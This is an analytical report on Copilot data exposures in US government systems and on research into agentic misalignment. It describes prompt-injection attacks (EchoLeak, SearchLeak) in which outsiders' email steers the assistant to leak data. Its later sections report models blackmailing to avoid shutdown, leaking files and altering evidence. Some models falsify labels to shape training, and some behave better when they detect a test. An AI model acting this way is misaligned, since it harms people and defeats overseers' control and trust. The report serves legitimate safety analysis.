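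Official statements confirm that files in government systems were left open too widely, but not that the product faults affected those systems. Public accounts of the faults don't cover GCC, GCC High or DoD separately, although Copilot's release dates make it unlikely that some of these clouds were affected.

| Case | Dates | Cause | What it exposed | Fix | Government clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
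| Veterans Affairs files | Complaint in November 2023; report in April 2025 | Permissions too broad | Patient, personnel and bank details | Private sites by default, training, automated checks | Confirmed in the department's systems |
| Air Force SharePoint | 2025 | Permissions, according to an Air Force email | Personal and health information; amount not published | Unspecified measures in 2025; new tools promised in June 2026 | Confirmed in the Air Force's systems |
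| CW1226324 | 21 January to at least 19 February 2026 | A code fault in Copilot | Users' own labelled drafts and sent mail | Microsoft's update | Not stated |
| EchoLeak | Reported in January 2025; fixed in May | Copilot could follow text from outsiders | Potentially mail, chats and files; no known theft | Microsoft's update | Not stated; GCC the likeliest |
| Missing audit entries | Reported in July 2025; fixed on 17 August | A logging fault in Copilot | No data, but the record of who used it was incomplete | Microsoft's update | Not stated; GCC the likeliest |

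### Open files at Veterans Affairs

In November 2023, an employee at a Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) medical center complained to the department's inspector general that anyone who searched for a colleague on the internal network could see documents the colleague had recently worked on. Some contained private information about other people.

VA OIG's *Improper Sharing of Sensitive Information on Cloud-Based Collaborative Applications* (2025) lists files that inspectors found by searching with an ordinary employee's access. They included patients' names with their scheduled procedures and the last four digits of their Social Security numbers, interview notes on job applicants, and old performance appraisals. A separate system for outside doctors contained full Social Security numbers and bank details, in some cases with a voided cheque. Any authorised VA employee in the country could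 have seen these files.

The software applied the permissions employees had set, but nobody was checking those permissions. In July 2024, VA had more than 200,000 SharePoint sites and more than 142,000 site administrators. One administrator told the inspectors that he or she couldn't monitor the roughly 800 pages at a single facility. Local privacy and security officers didn't review permissions. VA had a data loss prevention tool that warned employees when they shared sensitive information from OneDrive, but hadn't applied it widely to SharePoint.

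The cases the inspectors described did not involve an assistant. The inspectors finished their work in October 2024, about two months before Microsoft released licensed Copilot in its first government cloud. But Copilot relies on the same permissions, so it could have used the same files.

The case also bears on whether searching by name brings a mail and file system under the Privacy Act. VA had decided that its Microsoft 365 system needed no public notice under the Act because the department didn't intend employees to search it for people by name. Its privacy assessment covered only business contact details for VA employees. Yet the complaint began with a search for a colleague, and the inspectors found patient records. They considered this access contrary to the Act because they had no need to know the information, even though the permissions allowed it.

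VA responded by making Teams and SharePoint sites private by default, adding privacy labels, requiring training, and testing a tool to find and correct permission errors. VA OIG reports that it closed the last three of its six recommendations on 17 March 2026. Closure means that the office accepted VA's evidence of what it had done, not that it established how many files remain open. VA's technology leaders had told the inspectors that improper sharing would continue as long as users could share documents.

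### The Air Force's SharePoint exposure

The Air Force had a similar problem in 2025, but has published much less about it. In an email to airmen, the Air Force Personnel Center's technology directorate announced a "critical" exposure of personal and health information "related to USAF SharePoint permissions". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Investigating Privacy Compromise on SharePoint Sites*, a spokesperson confirmed that the email was authentic and said a preliminary investigation was under way.

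The email also said that the Air Force would block every SharePoint site and that Teams would be unavailable. But the magazine understood that the Air Force was still using the system while it took protective measures. Security Report's *US Air Force Probes Potential SharePoint-Linked Privacy Breach* also reported that some users still had access.

The hacks of SharePoint servers in July 2025 probably didn't cause this exposure. They targeted servers that organisations ran themselves, and Microsoft said they didn't affect SharePoint in Microsoft 365. The Air Force had already moved 6,823 sites to that cloud version, according to Carkhuff in *DAF reaches DAF365 Enterprise Services migration milestone*. The best available explanation is therefore the one in the email, which blamed permissions, though the spokesperson couldn't explain what had gone wrong with them.

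The public accounts don't mention an AI assistant. Unlike at VA, the timing doesn't rule one out, because Microsoft announced licensed Copilot for the DoD cloud in August 2025. It is also unknown how many people were affected, how long the exposure lasted, and whether anyone misused the information.

In a June 2026 memo, the Department of the Air Force (2026) announced new tools to help the owners of SharePoint and Teams sites enforce its rules. It wants "only properly governed content" to be discoverable across the organisation. That would limit what colleagues can find through search, and probably what Copilot can find for them. The department presented the tools as part of its wider security programme, so they may not be a response to the 2025 exposure. The memo also requires monthly reports of breaches that affect 250 or more people, to be passed on to Congress.

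The military had trouble configuring its collaboration tools before it had Copilot. DoD OIG's *DODIG-2023-079* (2023) criticised parts of the Department of Defense for deploying such tools during the pandemic without completing required security steps or applying all critical settings. In February 2023, a U.S. Special Operations Command email server on Azure was open to the internet without a password, probably because of human error. The Stack reported that nobody noticed for about two weeks. That mistake gave outsiders access, whereas the VA and Air Force cases involved people inside the organisation.

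### How common is oversharing?

Neither the VA nor the Air Force case provides a rate of oversharing. VA's inspectors chose not to count the exposed files. They judged that more oversharing was likely because the department had so many sites and they had found such sensitive material without an exhaustive search.

Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security firm Zenity, said his company had seen "many cases" in which agents revealed important information to employees who shouldn't have had access to it. Zenity has a commercial interest in the problem. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* relayed the claim from Fortune without a number or a named organisation. The article's main example, in which Copilot tells an employee that she is about to lose her job, comes from a fictional TikTok sketch.

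The article also cites a figure from Microsoft, a vendor, that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use active AI agents. That figure measures adoption, not how many files those companies have left open or how often agents reveal them.

### Labelled mail that Copilot summarised anyway

On 3 February 2026, Microsoft alerted customers that Copilot Chat was "improperly summarizing email messages". The alert, CW1226324, attracted little attention until BleepingComputer reported it about two weeks later. The fault was in the "work tab", which uses work data to answer questions.

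Copilot used messages in Sent Items and Drafts even when they had a confidential label and a DLP policy should have excluded them. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reported that inboxes were unaffected. But a sent reply often includes the message it answers, so text from incoming mail could still have reached Copilot.

The Stack, which saw a log of Microsoft's alerts, reported that the company found a code fault and began deploying a fix within three hours of first logging the problem. A week later, Microsoft said the problem had begun on 21 January. On 19 February, Microsoft was still monitoring the fix's rollout to the remaining customers.

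Microsoft said publicly that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is plausible, since the messages were in the user's own mailbox and she had written them. Microsoft also said its data protection policies had "remained intact", which is harder to accept. The policies may have stayed in place, but Copilot wasn't following them. An agency uses this kind of policy to keep Copilot away from text that the user is allowed to read.

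Suppose that Ruth Vance, the invented investigator from the earlier example, had sent her labelled email about Ana Bell's time sheets in January 2026, then asked Copilot to draft an update for her office on her week's work. Copilot could have included the allegation from her Sent folder, and she might have circulated it without noticing. Copilot would still have excluded the copy in Tom Keller's inbox, but if he had replied, his Copilot could have found the allegation in his Sent folder.

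Ordinary encryption wouldn't have solved this for Vance, because it doesn't restrict the sender's own Copilot. The DLP policy was the main protection for her sent mail.

The fault may also have been hard for administrators to detect. The DLP rule for labelled mail didn't support alerts, audit records or policy simulation when Microsoft previewed it in 2025, according to a copy of the company's notice in itelio's *Microsoft Purview* (2025). Unless Microsoft had added these features by 2026, an administrator would have had to ask Copilot about a labelled test message in Sent Items to learn that the policy wasn't working.

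Tony Redmond, who runs Office 365 for IT Pros, called the fault an "embarrassing security glitch" but argued that it didn't make labels and DLP policies bad tools. Harry Mylonas, a cloud governance architect, took it more seriously, because organisations often believe that applying a label meets their duty of care. The controls are still worth using, but during those weeks an agency that had configured them perfectly may have had no more protection in these two folders than an agency without them.

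The scale is unknown. TechInformed found no published figure for how many tenants or emails were affected, and no date for when the defect entered the software. Knutsson noted in *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* that Microsoft had classed the problem as an advisory, which usually indicates limited scope. Microsoft didn't answer The Stack's question about whether information had crossed boundaries within organisations.

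It is also unclear whether the fault reached U.S. government clouds. Agencies in all three could already have been relying on the rule for labelled mail. The company said it had deployed the update "worldwide for enterprise customers", but "worldwide" is also its name for its commercial cloud. My Big Plunge's *Microsoft Copilot Chat Error Exposes Confidential Emails to AI Tool* reported that a notice about the fault appeared on a support dashboard for England's National Health Service, where officials said that patient data had not reached unauthorised people.

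### When a stranger's email gives the instructions

An assistant that searches a mailbox reads text written by outsiders. Copilot puts the user's question and the messages it finds into one prompt. The model is supposed to answer the question and treat the messages as information, but it can't always tell the two apart. It may therefore follow text in an email that looks like instructions to the assistant, which researchers call prompt injection.

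Prompt injection can lead to data theft if the assistant also has access to private data and a way to send it out. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and says similar attacks had already turned up in a dozen products. Licensed Copilot has access to private data by design, and anyone who knows a user's email address can send instructions for it to read. Microsoft therefore has to stop the model from following those instructions or stop the data from leaving.

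EchoLeak was a flaw in Copilot that made data theft possible without the user clicking anything, which is why researchers called it a "zero-click" attack. Aim Security, a security company, discovered the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI* reported that Copilot was vulnerable with its default settings.

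Fortune (2025) reported that an attacker could have reached emails, spreadsheets and chats. Field Effect, a security company, also listed documents and SharePoint content. The attacker wouldn't have needed permission to open any of this, because Copilot would have retrieved it with the victim's permissions. The view-permission rule limits what Copilot can retrieve for a user, but it wouldn't have stopped the result from going to someone else.

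Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after Aim reported it, and customers didn't have to do anything. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that Microsoft published an advisory in June and rated the flaw critical. A Microsoft spokesperson told Fortune that the company had dealt with the problem before it affected customers and was adding further layers of defence.

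The public vulnerability record offers limited support for Microsoft's account. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) includes an assessment by the U.S. cybersecurity agency CISA, dated 14 June 2025, that lists known exploitation as "none". CISA also rated the flaw's possible technical impact as "total" and judged that attackers could have automated the attack.

The EchoLeak record names Microsoft 365 Copilot as the affected product but doesn't specify which clouds. GCC was the only government cloud with a general release of licensed Copilot before the May fix, so EchoLeak is very unlikely to have exposed ordinary users in the other two. Public information doesn't show whether GCC had the flaw or had some protection that the commercial service lacked.

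A similar flaw turned up after Copilot had reached all three government clouds. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Varonis described SearchLeak, which could have exposed emails, calendar details and indexed files. This time the user had to click a link, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026). Microsoft called the flaw critical, although it scored it 6.5 out of 10. The score in the U.S. National Vulnerability Database was 7.5.

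According to The Next Web, Microsoft also fixed SearchLeak and said it had no evidence of malicious use. Neither outlet said whether SearchLeak affected government clouds. The attack began with a link, so filtering incoming mail for hostile instructions wouldn't have been enough to stop it.

Government offices have to read messages from outsiders, such as benefits applicants and people who write to a congressional caseworker. The DLP rule for external mail would remove the most direct route for prompt injection, but it isn't yet available in the government clouds. It is also off by default, according to itelio's *Microsoft Purview* (2026), and an office that turned it on would lose Copilot's help with mail from the public.

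A GenAI.mil user could bring in the same kind of text by uploading an email, but without a mailbox connection the model would have much less private data to leak. In either product, the harmful instructions would come from an outsider, which is a different problem from a model misusing mail on its own initiative.

### File use missing from the audit log

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio was testing software that depended on the audit log when he happened to notice that Copilot sometimes used a file without listing it there. He then found that a user could cause this omission deliberately with an ordinary request.

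Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes Korman's exchanges with Microsoft. He reported the fault immediately, and Copilot's behaviour changed within days, before Microsoft told him it had confirmed the problem. On 2 August, Microsoft told him a full fix would come out on the 17th. It rated the fault "important" rather than "critical" and wouldn't give it a public vulnerability number, because customers didn't need to install anything. On 14 August, it told him it had no plans to inform customers.

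According to Korman, Bargury had found and disclosed the same fault a year earlier. If so, audit logs could have been incomplete for much longer than the six weeks between Korman's report and the fix.

Most of what is public about Microsoft's replies comes from Korman, whose company sells security products. AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry* describes the fault and the lack of notice as allegations. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an independent test after the fix in which the audit record listed the files Copilot had used. The test doesn't show how many earlier entries are missing.

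Microsoft's reason for not issuing a number makes sense if the number is meant to tell customers to install an update, but it doesn't address agencies that rely on old logs. Suppose a supervisor used Copilot in June 2025 to look at an employee's medical file, and the employee complained a year later. An investigator who didn't know about the fault might find no log entry for the file and clear the supervisor. The audit log may be the agency's only systematic record of such access.

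Investigators can also miss Copilot's use of a file even when the log is working properly, because Microsoft records that use as a Copilot interaction. A search limited to ordinary file-opening events won't find it.

As with EchoLeak, GCC is the government cloud most likely to have had the fault, based on the release dates. Microsoft announced the DoD release only three days before the fix, and the GCC High release came later. Microsoft hasn't published anything that confirms or rules out missing entries in GCC.

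Copilot Studio, which agencies in GCC can use to build and publish agents, had a separate gap in its logs. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that, for at least four weeks in August and September 2025, Microsoft didn't log four types of change to how people shared, published and secured agents. Microsoft fixed this by 5 October, but logging for two of the four types later became inconsistent and was still unreliable in March 2026. An agency might therefore be unable to tell who had opened an agent to more users. Datadog doesn't specify whether the gap affected government clouds.

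More complete logs also have a drawback. The law firm Redgrave points out that if a record shows which files Copilot consulted, the other side in a lawsuit may ask for those files. The agency could then have to argue about whether a file was relevant, even if Copilot had looked at it only briefly.

### Would government defaults have helped?

The main Copilot default in all three government clouds is to keep web search off. That setting wouldn't have restricted access to VA's open files, enforced a DLP policy in Copilot or filled a gap in the audit log. It probably wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak either, because that attack didn't send data out through an ordinary web search.

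GCC's defaults for agents and outside connections can reduce how much data an attacker could reach through Copilot. But Copilot can still reach the user's mailbox and files, which were the data at risk in EchoLeak.

Copilot's late release probably protected GCC High and DoD from the 2025 faults better than any setting did. All three clouds now have Copilot, so that protection is gone. Microsoft is also starting to let unlicensed government employees ask Copilot Chat about their whole inbox, which will give it access to mail from outsiders in many more accounts. Washington State leaves Copilot Chat off until an agency decides to use it, and a similar default elsewhere would give officials time to consider this risk.

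Making sites private by default, as VA did after its inspectors' review, would have reduced the harm from careless sharing. Microsoft's setting for hiding risky SharePoint sites from Copilot could have helped too, but administrators have to turn it on. Both measures could also limit the damage from a product fault. After SearchLeak, Varonis advised organisations to tighten access so that Copilot indexes less and the next flaw exposes less. Tighter access wouldn't have helped with CW1226324, because the labelled messages were in the author's own mailbox, where she needs access to them.

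Bargury is less hopeful about restricting access. He compares keeping sensitive data away from agents to "a game of Whac-a-Mole" and recommends that organisations watch for misuse and react quickly. His company's business gives him a reason to favour monitoring, but VA's 200,000 sites suggest he is right that getting every permission correct is hard. Monitoring would still have missed some of Copilot's file use in 2025, because the log had no entries for it.

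## How close is this access to the experiments in which models misused email?

Prompt injection depends on an outsider who writes harmful instructions. In June 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that models could also misuse a company's email without being told to. They called this agentic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its own organisation to preserve itself or to pursue what it takes to be its task.

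Like the models in those experiments, licensed Copilot in a government tenant can search a lot of mail full of personal details. But it answers one user's questions, and the user decides what to send. Agents that can take actions may be closer to the experiments, depending on settings that agencies haven't published.

### The 2025 experiments

The researchers tested 16 models from several companies in simulated workplaces. In the best-known scenario, the model could read company email and act without asking anyone. It learned from the email that an executive named Kyle Johnson was having an affair, and that the company would shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day. According to VentureBeat, Claude wrote to Johnson, threatened to send details of the affair to the board and others, and told him, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

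Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Fortune (2025) called DeepSeek's rate the lowest, but the caption of a chart that VentureBeat reproduced gives a range of 65% to 96%, so at least one model must have had a lower rate.

The researchers varied the scenario to find out what triggered the behaviour:

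- They kept the threat but removed the conflict of goals, by telling models that a newer model with the same objectives would replace them. Some still turned to blackmail.
- They kept the conflict but removed the threat. All 16 models leaked confidential documents in at least some runs when the company's new direction clashed with the goal they had been given. One set of leak tests involved a military contractor's blueprints.
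- They told models not to use personal affairs as leverage. Blackmail fell from 96% to 37%.

The researchers also asked Claude to judge whether the situation was real. Claude blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded the scenario was real and 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was being tested. The 55.1% figure isn't an estimate of how often Claude would blackmail in a real workplace. Because the runs were grouped by Claude's own conclusions, the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

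Models also misused email in ways other than blackmail. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 emailed Johnson's wife about the affair, posing as an automated security system and citing a company policy that didn't exist. In a more extreme scenario, most models cancelled an emergency alert and left an executive to die. Fortune reported that Anthropic itself called that setup "extremely contrived".

The researchers deliberately left out human review and software that monitors a model's output. One of them, Benjamin Wright, told VentureBeat that both "remain viable safeguards". The rates therefore apply to models working without supervision and don't measure how many of the threats a reviewer would have stopped.

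### What newer models did

The models in that study are now old, and their successors do much better on the same test. Anthropic reports in *Teaching Claude why* that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has engaged in blackmail in it. The company attributes the earlier failures mainly to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and rarely involved tools. That training worked well enough for chatbots but didn't carry over to agents.

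However, a perfect score on a known test can mislead. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same work, discloses that Anthropic trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but the model still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. The later models did not have this training, so their scores are better evidence of a general improvement.

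Outside researchers got a similar result from a small sample. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage on four newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They gave the models tools to read, send and forward email and to search files. None of the 48 runs ended in a harmful action, although some blackmail runs hit a length limit before the model had finished refusing. Cooper and Velásquez think the companies may have trained their models to refuse these well-known scenarios, and recommend harder, less public ones. Kutasov and colleagues confirm that explanation for Haiku 4.5, one of the four models.

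Models may also behave well because they recognise a test. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a study of whether agents would cover up crimes, several models usually said they were in an evaluation when asked directly. But the transcripts suggested that the question itself had made them suspect one, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had suspected a test in the main experiment.

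Anthropic's researchers used a more direct method, suppressing the signals inside Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to awareness of a test. Its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%, which is far below 96% but means part of the model's good score depended on recognising the test.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) reports that experiment and new simulations of 14 more recent models. The researchers looked for new kinds of failure and found several, including covert sabotage of a research project. Two are directly relevant to office mail and files. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file and helped a user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. In another scenario, a company founder asked for help hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In 13 of 20 runs, GPT-5.5 altered company records that could have served as evidence. GPT-5.4 did so in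 17 of 20, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

Lynch and colleagues repeatedly revised the scenarios behind those numbers to bring out failures, so the numbers are weak evidence of how often an ordinary office request would go wrong. They also warn against using the numbers to rank models.

### The conditions side by side

The 2025 blackmail scenario combined six conditions. The table shows whether each applies to Copilot when a licensed user runs it in Microsoft's DoD cloud, a Copilot agent with actions, and a custom agent that a user has built on GenAI.mil. "Not published" means the answer depends on settings or instructions that aren't public.

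| Condition | Licensed Copilot user in DoD | Copilot agent with actions | GenAI.mil custom agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad reading of mail | Present | Not published; depends on its data sources | Absent in one user's account of Gemini; not published for later models |
| Sensitive personal content | Present | Not published; depends on its data sources | Not published; the Marine Corps forbids uploading it |
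| Sending without approval | Absent; the user sends | Not published | Absent in one user's account of Gemini; not published for later models |
| A continuing goal | Absent; the user asks one thing at a time | Not published; it has standing instructions | Not published; it has saved instructions |
| A perceived threat | Absent in ordinary use | Not published | Not published |
| Little supervision | Absent; the user reads each answer | Not published | Not published |

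The licensed user's column is the easiest to fill in because Microsoft documents the product. Its least certain entry is the threat of replacement. Nobody has reason to tell Copilot that it will soon be replaced, but an official who manages software contracts may well have mail about dropping it. If she asks about next year's budget, Copilot could give the model those messages. The model would then have read about its replacement, but it would have no means of contacting anyone and no task beyond the budget question.

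An agent with actions might have no access to mail, or it might have both a mailbox and a program that sends messages, depending on what a developer has connected. Standing instructions such as "keep overdue requests to a minimum" are a kind of goal, but a much weaker one than in the experiments, where the company came to oppose the model's goal.

The official descriptions of GenAI.mil agents are too vague to settle most of the third column. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* announced agents that could "perform multi-step tasks, ingest various data sources, and be shared with teams". Its examples were after-action reports, memos based on images containing CUI, and tools for analysing financial data. None requires access to a mailbox, and "various data sources" could just mean several kinds of uploaded file. DefenseScoop (2026) repeated the phrase in its report on the launch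 without specifying the data sources.

Google Cloud advertises a registry in Gemini for Government that lets administrators see active agents and the data they draw on, but the Pentagon hasn't published who monitors the registry or whether anyone reviews an agent before its creator shares it. With so many custom agents on the portal, checking each one by hand would take a lot of work.

### The case for taking the experiments seriously

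The researchers had to invent an affair and plant it in a fictional company's email. A government mailbox may already hold medical letters, disciplinary allegations and bank details, which an official or a model could use to put pressure on someone.

Wright's main advice to companies was to watch how broad their agents' permissions are. His team also recommended giving AI systems information on a need-to-know basis, as employers do with staff. Copilot's permission check doesn't test whether the information is needed. By this reasoning, an agency that turns on Copilot before cleaning up its permissions removes one of the barriers the researchers wanted to keep.

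In the newer simulations, the model doesn't always need a motive of its own. When Gemini helped the board member, the user supplied the motive. Suppose Tom Keller, the invented supervisor from the earlier example, asks Copilot to find something embarrassing about Ana Bell and draft a message that will make her withdraw a grievance against him. Copilot's inability to send the message doesn't protect Bell, because Keller can send it himself. Her protection depends on whether the model refuses and whether Keller expects an investigator to read his prompts.

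The public tests don't show how often Copilot would refuse. The researchers tested the models in their own simulations, without Microsoft's instructions and filters. Lynch and colleagues also didn't test the OpenAI models that Copilot was using in the government clouds in April 2026.

### The case for treating them as remote

The opposing argument is that Copilot does nothing resembling the experiments when nobody is asking it anything. The model in the blackmail scenario worked through email on its own, had a goal to protect and could contact its target, whereas a licensed user's Copilot answers a question and stops. Even if its search found evidence of an affair, a threat would appear on the screen of the person who had asked the question, and that person would probably report it.

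Aengus Lynch, who worked on both studies, similarly told VentureBeat that the systems in use in 2025 were "largely gated through permission barriers" that kept them from doing what the models had done in the demonstrations.

The artificial setup is another reason for doubt. The model had a deadline of a few hours, a compromising secret and a target within reach, which steered it towards blackmail and left it few other ways to save itself. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that Claude read the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction might. A question about travel dates is much less likely to prompt such a story.

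But a shortage of options can't explain every failure. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label whether other models had followed instructions, and told them that the labels would shape future training. When the researchers added an explicit option to decline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave a false label in 26.7% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 16.7%, apparently to protect behaviour they treated as right. The test didn't involve mail, and the researchers had picked examples on which Claude models were likely to have strong views. GPT-5.5 labelled 86.7% of these examples correctly.

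A model that can't send a message might also persuade someone else to send it. In a simulated Anthropic office, Claude Opus 4.5 acted as an assistant called Atlas, which concluded that the company was hiding a bad safety result. The mail system blocked Atlas when it tried to email outside auditors. Atlas then gave a nervous junior researcher the evidence, told her which channels were open to her and drafted a question that she posted outside the company. However, Atlas could message colleagues at any time, while Copilot has to wait for a request from its user. Leaks by the models themselves were rare in this scenario, at no more than 3 in 20 runs for any model.

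For an ordinary licensed user, the second case is stronger on unprompted blackmail. It is weaker on misuse that a user requests, because Keller needs Copilot only for the search and the draft.

### What agents with actions change

The argument from permission barriers is weaker for agents that can take actions, because they may not need a person's approval for each step. An agency that lets such an agent read a mailbox and send mail has recreated the two abilities that blackmail requires. Requiring a person to confirm each message would make the setup much less like the experiment. Wright's team recommended human oversight of any action that can't be undone, which would include sending an email.

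The argument that these assistants have little motive to misuse email still mostly holds. A user still starts the conversation, and little in the task of handling travel requests would lead an agent to resist being replaced. The argument would be weaker for an agent that runs overnight towards a fixed target.

Given Anthropic's finding about chat-based training, an agency shouldn't assume that an assistant with a good record of answering questions will behave as well once it can act. Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged a fictional cancer research project much more often when the prompt gave it a name other than Claude. Agencies often give their agents names and roles. It isn't known whether being given a different name affects the OpenAI models behind Copilot in the same way.

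Agents' ability to act strengthens the argument for focusing on access, because it makes every overly broad permission riskier. An overshared personnel file could already turn up in an answer, and an agent could now also copy its contents into a case record or a message, either because it misunderstood a request or because its user wanted it to.

### Has it happened in government?

No public report describes a deployed U.S. government assistant blackmailing anyone, leaking mail on its own initiative or otherwise misusing correspondence as the models did in these experiments. The faults that affected Copilot, such as its use of labelled mail, were errors in Microsoft's software. As of June 2025, Anthropic's researchers hadn't seen agentic misalignment in any real deployment.

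That has since changed outside government. Lynch and colleagues describe an agent known as MJ Rathbun that ran on OpenClaw, software that gives a model broad permissions to act on its owner's behalf. The agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. To do this, it needed only the ability to publish without anyone's approval, not access to a mailbox or a secret.

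The lack of government cases is reassuring about Copilot's ordinary use, which goes back almost two years in GCC. It is much weaker evidence about agents with actions, which are newer, and about requests like Keller's, because Copilot's role in them would be hard to detect. If Copilot wrote the message and Keller sent it under his own name, Bell would see a threat from her supervisor, and only a search of his saved prompts would reveal that an assistant had helped.
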